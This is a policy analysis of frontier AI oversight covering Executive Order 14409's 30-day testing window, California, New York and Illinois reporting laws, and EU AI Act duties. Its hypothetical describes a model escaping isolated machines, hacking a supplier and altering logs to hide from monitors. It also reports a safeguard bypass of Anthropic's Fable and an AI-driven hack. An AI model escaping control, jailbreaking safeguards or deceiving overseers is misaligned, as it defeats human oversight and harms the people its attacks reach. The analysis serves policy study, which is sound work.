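Keeping such a benchmark secret keeps it out of models' training data, as with Scale AI's chemistry questions. Publishing a test based on real weaknesses in American systems would also help attackers. The law firm Ropes & Gray objects that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold. It adds that the public can't comment on the criteria, though it usually can when the federal government sets a standard. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could perhaps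 learn its model's score without seeing the questions. That would help with the model it has just built, but much less with planning the next one.

The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave expert help with a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Under Section 3(b), a developer in the voluntary framework can first ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. To answer, the government has to use the model or rely on the developer's own results, so some access has to come before the early access that the order later describes. The order does not specify whether the time this takes counts towards the limit.

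The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These partners receive the model before the public does, so the 30 days end before the public launch, although JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes them as running up to it. If the government gets a model on June 1 and uses the full period, the first trusted partners get it on July 1. The public might get it in August, two months after the government did. The order sets no minimum, so a company could give officials only two days with the model and still comply.

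Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone authorized to handle the model steals or leaks it. Limits on use may matter as much to a developer, because the government is also a customer. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, the Congressional Research Service notes. Without a firm limit on use, an agency that received a model for testing might use it for its own operations.

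The order does not specify any of these protections. Ropes & Gray advised developers in June to examine the terms closely before taking part, because the details were still open to negotiation. Under its general provisions, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a company whose model leaked from a government office could not sue for breach of the order. It would have to rely on a separate agreement or other law.

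Finally, the developer and the government select the trusted partners together. The purpose is defensive, as a hospital or bank that gets a powerful hacking model early can use it to find and repair its own weaknesses before criminals have anything comparable. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But early access is also commercially valuable, and Ropes & Gray warns of a tiered system in which some companies get the most capable models before their competitors do.

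Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 as the basis for a licensing scheme, but the order's general provisions expressly preserve the powers they have under other laws.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 that would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. According to the lobbying firm BGR, he rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks then secured the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary while others argued for making it mandatory.

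The companies' main worry about a 90-day review was delay. They also feared that it would stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The White House's September request about British testers had that effect, even with the shorter window. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had supported the draft, while Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks had opposed it.

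Ninety days is long compared with the time between recent releases. OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 and launched GPT-6 Sol on September 22, slightly less than 90 days later. If the government had used the full period for each model, its review of one would have ended about when the next was ready. Trusted partners would also have spent those months without the tool meant to help them repair their systems.

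Thirty days is enough time to run many tests. Three hundred attempts of four hours each would take 50 days if run one after another, but only 40 hours if run on thirty copies of the model at once. The testers' work is harder to speed up. They have to build realistic networks, try different prompts and tools, and read enough transcripts to find out why runs failed. They may also need to repeat tests if the developer keeps training the model during the review. A month therefore seems reasonable for a well-staffed team that has its tests ready, but short for a team that has to design them after the model arrives.

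Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thinks the industry gained little beyond the shorter window. The government still sets the standard for a covered model and helps choose who gets it first. In his view, Sacks delayed the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

### The framework finished in August

The agencies completed the framework by their August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this on August 3 and announced a meeting with companies for the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that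 the White House did not disclose the document, the measures used in the tests or the date when companies would begin using the framework. The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the secrecy has since led to a lawsuit.

The public therefore does not know how the government resolved the questions the order left open, such as when the 30 days begin and what officials may use a model for. Companies that attended the August meeting may know, but a smaller developer deciding whether to take part may have only the order to rely on.

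### How voluntary the scheme is

Developers can formally decline all of this, but events in the summer of 2026 make participation look less voluntary. In late June, before the framework existed, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and at first only government-approved organisations could use the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

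The limits ended about two weeks later. Smillie reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026) that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials but did not say what OpenAI had changed. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying that no company needs one.

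The official was right that OpenAI did not need a licence. But earlier in June the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them. That would have been a warning to any company considering whether to refuse such a request. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI, which is part of the same department, so signing an agreement evidently does not protect a company from the government's other powers. Fear of similar treatment cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, though. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, and the White House had already previewed the model.

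In July the dispute shifted to who would choose the trusted partners. Anthropic and OpenAI had each given selected organisations early use of their strongest cyber models, and had chosen those organisations themselves. People familiar with the administration's plans told CNBC that the government would now decide who could join, according to a ChinaTechNews repost, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One said the White House would approve access through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse where government and companies work together to find and fix software flaws. A White House official replied that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The order describes developers and the government selecting partners together, which matches neither account. If the anonymous accounts are accurate, practice had departed from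 the order within six weeks.

A developer that declines may also face pressure without a government order. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large companies take part, participation will start to look like the normal standard of care, and companies that stay out may face informal pressure or reputational damage. Investors, insurers and large customers might ask why a company had refused. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Once companies plan launches around a review, those that skip it will have to explain why.

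Companies outside the United States have a different reason to decline. Ropes & Gray points out that they would be submitting their models to an American intelligence agency for secret evaluation, which their own governments might regard as a security risk. Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer, and they are not far behind American ones. CNBC reported in July that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, had largely caught up with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable. Sacks called this "concerning" and argued that other countries would not follow American rules. His argument supports short reviews more than it supports having none, because American hospitals and banks would still benefit from an early warning about American models.

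### The gaps in a voluntary scheme

The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the order could leave dangerous models unexamined. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to reveal the risks.

The first gap is the hardest to close by agreement, because a company with a worrying result has the most to lose from showing it to officials. The government could narrow the second gap by adding biological and chemical capabilities to the threshold, but it would need experts outside the NSA to judge them, since the NSA specializes in codes and computer networks. Better preparation would help with the third, because testers who have worked on a developer's previous models need less time with the next one.

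Funding could be another limit. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for work such as building the benchmark. It also says that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results. The answers would give officials some of the context that a score alone lacks, but a company could avoid the questions by not taking part.

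JURIST reported that Congressman Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, criticised the order for continuing to allow companies to release powerful models. The Congressional Research Service takes no side but suggests Congress might consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing of certain models before release.

The administration instead chose another promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should set up. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks it. A committee of independent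 board members receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

An outside auditor with full access could find things a government tester with 30 days would miss. But under this design the auditor reports to the company's board, and officials may never see the findings. The accord adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not among the signatories.

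Supporters of voluntary agreements argue that they can adapt faster than statutes. NIST says its own agreements are flexible enough to respond rapidly to advances in AI. Recent changes give this argument some support. NIST and the companies revised the first two agreements and added three more in less than two years, and the White House took less than two weeks to cut the window in the executive order from 90 days to 30. A 2024 law that prescribed particular hacking tests would probably have needed rewriting by 2026.

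However, the same flexibility allowed the White House to interrupt British testing with a request and restore it less than three weeks after the request became public. Companies planning launches and British officials planning tests cannot rely on arrangements that change so quickly. The speed of AI progress is a good reason to let an agency choose and revise the tests, but a legislature could allow this while still requiring developers to provide their models, so it does not justify making access optional.

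## Reporting duties written into law

California, New York and Illinois require documents from developers, including reports of serious incidents and confidential summaries of the risks from models used internally. No American statute makes a developer hand over its model for government testing. The European Union also requires documents, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to the model itself.

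### The federal duty of 2023

President Biden created the first federal reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Companies that were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or planned to, had to tell the government about the training, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, companies had to report results on subjects listed in the order, including finding and exploiting software flaws. The duty applied whether or not the company released the model.

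In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made this reporting quarterly. Companies would have told the department whether they were training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. The department would then have sent them questions about their testing and security and given them 30 days to answer. It never finalised the rule. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

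The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 resemble those in Biden's repealed order. But Biden's order required companies to report test results, whereas Trump's invites them to offer their models. Bills before Congress would restore a federal reporting duty, but none has passed.

### Three state laws with shared definitions

All three states use the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order, which is no longer in force. They count later training as well as the first run, so a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune it exceeds the threshold. The laws call such a company a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

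The laws cover "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Help with one of these weapons therefore counts even if a person directs every step, but help with hacking does not. For example, a model that makes a criminal gang far better at hacking hospitals may fall outside the definition as long as the gang supervises it.

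The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Lawmakers wrote in its findings that developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and the final text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) closely follows California's law. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly,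 SB 315), and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

OpenAI has endorsed this shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The table compares the three laws with the European rules. The last column combines the binding EU AI Act with the safety chapter of the Act's Code of Practice, a detailed guide that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act.

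| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
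| **What they send** | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | Notification; Model Report; incident reports; documents on request |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency; also the Attorney General for incidents and audits | EU AI Office |
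| **Incident deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Other deadlines** | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | As in California, but the office must agree to another schedule | Summaries as in New York; audit report within 30 days of receipt | Notification within two weeks; Model Report by market release |
| **What may stay unpublished** | Incident reports and internal-use summaries; redacted parts of published documents | As in California | As in California, plus the unredacted audit report | Most of the Model Report; a summary is public where needed |
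| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. Paying California's fine might cost a company less than delaying a launch by a week, but it would also have to consider how a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would look to customers and investors.

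The main penalty clauses in all three state laws apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that has trained a model above the threshold but sold little must still report incidents, though it faces even less risk of a state penalty if it doesn't.

### What counts as an incident

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents a marked departure from California's 15 days. California's period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could spend a week deciding whether an event qualifies and argue that it discovered the incident only then. New York's period begins as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and Illinois uses the same test.

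Before any of these deadlines matters, though, something has to count as a critical safety incident. The three laws list the same four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
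- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Three of these require harm to have occurred already. If foreign spies copy the weights of a company's best model and nobody is hurt, none of the three laws requires the company to report the theft as an incident. The spies may have had the model for a year before the theft leads to an injury. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition that also covers a theft causing only property damage, so the California Legislature seems to have considered such cases and left them out of the reporting duty.

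The fourth kind of incident is the only one that can warn officials before anyone is harmed. It excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer that tested thoroughly would have to report far more often than one that hardly tested. But a developer can only report deception it notices, and models are getting better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning.

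SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, which is close to what many people would picture as an AI safety incident. SB 53 did not require a report unless the hack caused bodily injury or catastrophic damage, or the models had deceived OpenAI in the way described above.

A report of a qualifying incident can be very short. Under California's and New York's laws, the official form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Developers can amend their reports later. This is about right for a 72-hour deadline, since a company that had to explain the cause before filing would file late. But neither law sets a deadline for a fuller account. New York's office can ask for one by regulation, because the statute allows it to add post-incident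 information to what it requests.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send each state a summary, usually every three months, of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using their models internally. This is the only regular report to the states about models that the public cannot use. Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 does not specify what the summary should contain.

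The duty is narrower than the word "any" suggests. A developer must summarise the assessments it carries out, but the clause does not itself require it to carry one out. That requirement comes indirectly, from the safety framework that each large developer must publish and follow, which describes how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use. If the framework commits the developer to an assessment before every major internal deployment, officials should hear about each of these. If it commits the developer to one a year, three of the four quarterly summaries may contain nothing new.

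Still, the framework is now binding. A developer can be penalized in all three states for failing to follow its own framework, and one that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. xAI gave no explanation when it replaced "would" with "may" in 2025. A company that weakened its framework in the same way today would have to explain the change if it was material. But a developer can avoid much of this by writing a vague framework from the start, because vague commitments are hard to violate.

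The frameworks that California and New York require cover the same ten subjects, but New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one, while California asks only how they approach it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks identical despite this difference. If New York's office enforces the "in detail" requirement, the frameworks could become considerably more useful.

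The states also differ in what they can do with a summary. New York's office may pass summaries to other government bodies at its discretion. SB 53 expressly allows California to pass on incident reports and reports from employees, but does not mention internal-use summaries. Staff may see those only if they have a specific need to know. California's emergency office could be the first public body to learn of a model with dangerous hacking abilities, yet have no clear authority to tell the federal agencies that defend networks. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help states that lack the staff to interpret such reports alone.

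### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. The report, which can be part of a system card, summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The laws do not require the developer to disclose the number of attempts, the elicitation methods or the transcripts, so it could comply by reporting only that it tested the model and found the risk acceptable.

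Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, so a company can send an unreleased model to CAISI, or to the NSA under Executive Order 14409, without having to publish anything. But a trusted partner that receives the model next, such as a bank that uses it to find flaws in its own software, is a third party using the model, so the developer would probably have to publish its report before the partner gets access, rather than weeks later at the public launch.

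Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule could matter as much as the reporting duties. A short summary may leave out almost everything, but a developer risks a penalty if it calls a model safe after a test has shown the opposite.

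### Registration in New York and audits in Illinois

New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to register. New York's form covers the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, but nothing about its models' abilities. The office that collects the form, known by the acronym DIGIT, opened registration in November 2026. *EconoTimes' New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act (2026)* reported that the state's attorney general announced a team on November 17 to enforce the law. A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.07% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Developers also share the cost of running the office, which gives it a source of money outside the state's general budget.

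Illinois's audit requirement goes further than anything in the other two states' laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and starting a year later, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes.

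The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's transparency rules, including the duty to follow its own framework, but does not have to test whether a model is dangerous. A company could therefore promise very little in its framework, do what it promised, and receive a clean report about a model that no outsider has tested. The most valuable part of the report for an official may be the assessment of internal controls, which should show whether the people responsible for safety have real authority.

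If the emergency agency or the Attorney General asks to see the report, the developer may give them a copy with the same redactions it makes for the public. The auditor will therefore often know more than the state does.

### The European duties

The EU AI Act applies to many more models than the state laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing this threshold, or of learning that one will. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the notice can come long before the model is finished. The AI Office then knows that a large model is coming, but learns little from the notice about what the model will be able to do.

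The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". They must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request.

Under the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model on the European market. If a developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version on time, the office can allow up to 15 more business days for the full report. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where possible, how the scores compare with those of humans. The developer must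 also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the office can ask for more.

This comes closer than any American law to a report that an official could use. Five samples are too few to estimate how often a model cheats, but they are chosen at random, so the developer cannot pick only the flattering ones. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary. A developer normally has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

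The code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so a developer would have to report it in Europe within five days, but would not have to report it as an incident in California. The code also requires a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

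Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The AI Office will probably ask non-signatories more questions, because it has no agreed format for their answers.

The duties had applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and fine a company that supplies incorrect or misleading ones. The office can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including to source code. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the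 market before August 2025 comply.

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes would mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring. They would not alter the reporting duties for general-purpose models or the August 2026 date for enforcing them.

### One dangerous finding, followed through each law

A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in revenue, headquarters in San Francisco, and some engineers in New York and Chicago. It has signed the European code. It has used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that writes code inside the company, and it has no plans to sell the model. On Monday, March 1, 2027, its testers give the model the imitation network, and the model breaks in on 19 of 20 attempts without human help. The company sent its most recent quarterly summaries to the three states the Friday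 before.

The developer does not have to tell any of the three states that Monday. The model has not hurt or deceived anyone, so there is no critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only incidents that pose an imminent danger. The next summaries are due at the end of May, almost three months later, and may not include the finding. They must cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the developer concludes that its own engineers are unlikely to lose control of the model, and that the real danger is a thief who would direct the attacks himself, it could argue that the summaries need not include the finding.

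New York's law applies only because engineers there use the model. If the company ran the model on servers in Texas and only staff in San Francisco used it, the law would not require a report about it.

The company has no legal duty to tell the federal government. It can choose to inform CAISI, and probably should if it has a testing agreement. Executive Order 14409 is of little help because its 30-day period is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, and the company plans no such release. UK AISI would also depend on the company to volunteer the information.

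In Europe, the duty to report depends on how the company uses the model. The Act regulates models placed on the EU market, and its introductory text exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only writes research code would probably be exempt. If the company later sells it in Europe, the break-in results belong in the Model Report, which is due by the day of release. The AI Office might also learn of the finding indirectly. Charnock and colleagues quote a clause in the code that requires a Model Report to describe how a model has been used, including in the development of other models. But that clause applies to the model on sale. If the internal model helped to build it, the office might have to ask about the internal model by name, which it can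 do only if it knows that the model exists.

Suppose that at noon on Saturday, March 20, the company finds that the model has left its isolated machines, broken into a supplier's server and caused $20 million in damage. The damage is far below $1 billion and nobody is injured, so on the most natural reading of the state laws, the company still has no incident to report. Then an engineer discovers that the model altered its activity logs to hide the break-in from the company's monitors. That is deception against the developer, and after a successful attack on a real company, the developer would find it hard to argue that the deception had not materially increased catastrophic risk.

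If the engineer finds the altered logs the same afternoon, the company must report to New York and Illinois by Tuesday, March 23, and to California by April 4. If the model was also on sale in Europe, the company would have until March 25 to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. Officials in New York would learn about the incident three weeks after the company first knew what the model could do, and officials in California possibly five weeks after.

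An employee could tell officials sooner. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. A tester who saw the 19 break-ins on March 1 could have gone to California's attorney general that day if the tester had reasonable cause to believe the danger was that serious. New York's final text contains no such protection. Relying on employees is a poor substitute for a duty on the company, because one person has to risk a career over a judgment that the company's lawyers may dispute.

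The federal duty that Trump repealed would have covered this finding. Biden's order specifically required companies to report red-team results on software exploits, whether or not they had released the model, but under the rule proposed in 2024 the government might not have received them until the next quarter. Pistillo and Stix propose a notice triggered by a capability, which none of the three states requires. This would be faster because the company would have to report the break-ins as soon as its tests revealed them.

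New York could come closest to requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities in internal models without a new statute. Its office may consider additional reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency, and such a rule would seem to fit that purpose. Developers could argue in court that the legislature chose to regulate incidents, not test results. The federal government might also object, since President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

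All three states also let a developer meet certain state duties by following an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, once the state has approved it. The standard can be a guidance document, which is not normally binding. But a developer that chooses to follow it and then fails to do so breaks state law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. If the administration wrote voluntary guidance on incidents that was as strict as the state laws, California could end up enforcing it.

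## What a government can do once it has the results

A law can require developers to report dangerous findings to a government office without giving that office any power over the model. Suppose officials learn that an unreleased model broke into its developer's simulated network on seven of twenty attempts. Depending on their legal powers, they could respond in ways that range from advising the developer privately to ordering it to withdraw the model. Stronger responses need better evidence and a firmer legal basis, because a mistake would do more harm to the developer and its customers.

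### From private advice to withdrawal

To advise a developer privately, a government needs only a finding that the developer's engineers can reproduce. This requires no legal power, so CAISI and UK AISI can both do it, and the developer decides how to respond. If the testers are wrong, the developer loses a few hours checking the finding.

Officials can also warn the people a model might harm and help them patch their systems. A score of seven out of twenty is not enough for this, because officials need to know what kinds of system the model can break into and, ideally, which flaws it used. Any agency can publish a warning, as the NSA did with its December 2026 notice about encryption. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch their systems, but it can usually only advise hospitals and banks. Patching also protects a system if a rival company or a thief later obtains a model with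 the same capabilities, which action against one developer can't do.

Federal agencies buy AI models, and under ordinary procurement rules they can turn a model down or require extra safeguards in the contract. They need only show that the model does not suit their own work. A refusal does not always mean that an agency found the model unsafe, though other buyers may assume so. For example, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models.

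Test results also let officials check what a company tells the public. If the developer in the example advertises its model as unable to attack networks, seven successes contradict the advertisement, provided they came from the version on sale. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois penalise false statements about catastrophic risk. Officials can make this check by comparing the company's statements with its records, without deciding how much danger is acceptable.

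A government needs less evidence of danger to demand more tests than to take any other step, because the purpose of the tests is to find out more. A gap in the report is reason enough, for example if it omits the time limit or the developer tried only one poor prompt. The EU AI Office can demand documents and, if they don't settle the matter, test the model itself, while CAISI can only ask the developer to cooperate.

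Officials might instead want the developer to release the model only to certain customers, or with some functions switched off. They would need evidence that the danger depends on who has the model or on those functions. No American statute gives an agency general power to impose such limits on AI models. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the administration's request.

Before ordering a developer to withdraw a model, officials should have evidence that the model gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere, and that no milder measure would work in time. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine one that does not comply. The US Congress has passed no equivalent, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law instead.

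### The directive of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, which was better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, to find weaknesses in their own systems.

Before Fable launched, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch date several times and heard no objection (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).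 If both accounts are right, officials had early access and advance notice, which is most of what a voluntary scheme can offer.

The finding that alarmed officials came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which was testing the released product. Amazon's researchers got Fable to give them information that an attacker could use and that Fable's safeguards should have blocked. Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy told Bessent that other companies' models worried him too. The administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, the Korean outlet Digital Today reported.

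The two sides describe the next day differently. An administration official told Axios that officials had talked with Anthropic for hours, trying to get it to pull the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

The Commerce Department's letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

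Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order's ban on foreigners using the models therefore covered foreign customers in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

Anthropic complied but objected. It said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass, which was essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. After reviewing a report that it believed was the basis for the order, it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that requiring every company to withdraw products over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

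### The government's case

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, gave the administration's account the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or take the model down, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his main argument, that a bypass that makes a cyberweapon usable is hard to call minor. Anthropic had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release without safeguards. Officials who believed this had reason to worry about any bypass, even one that had so far revealed little.

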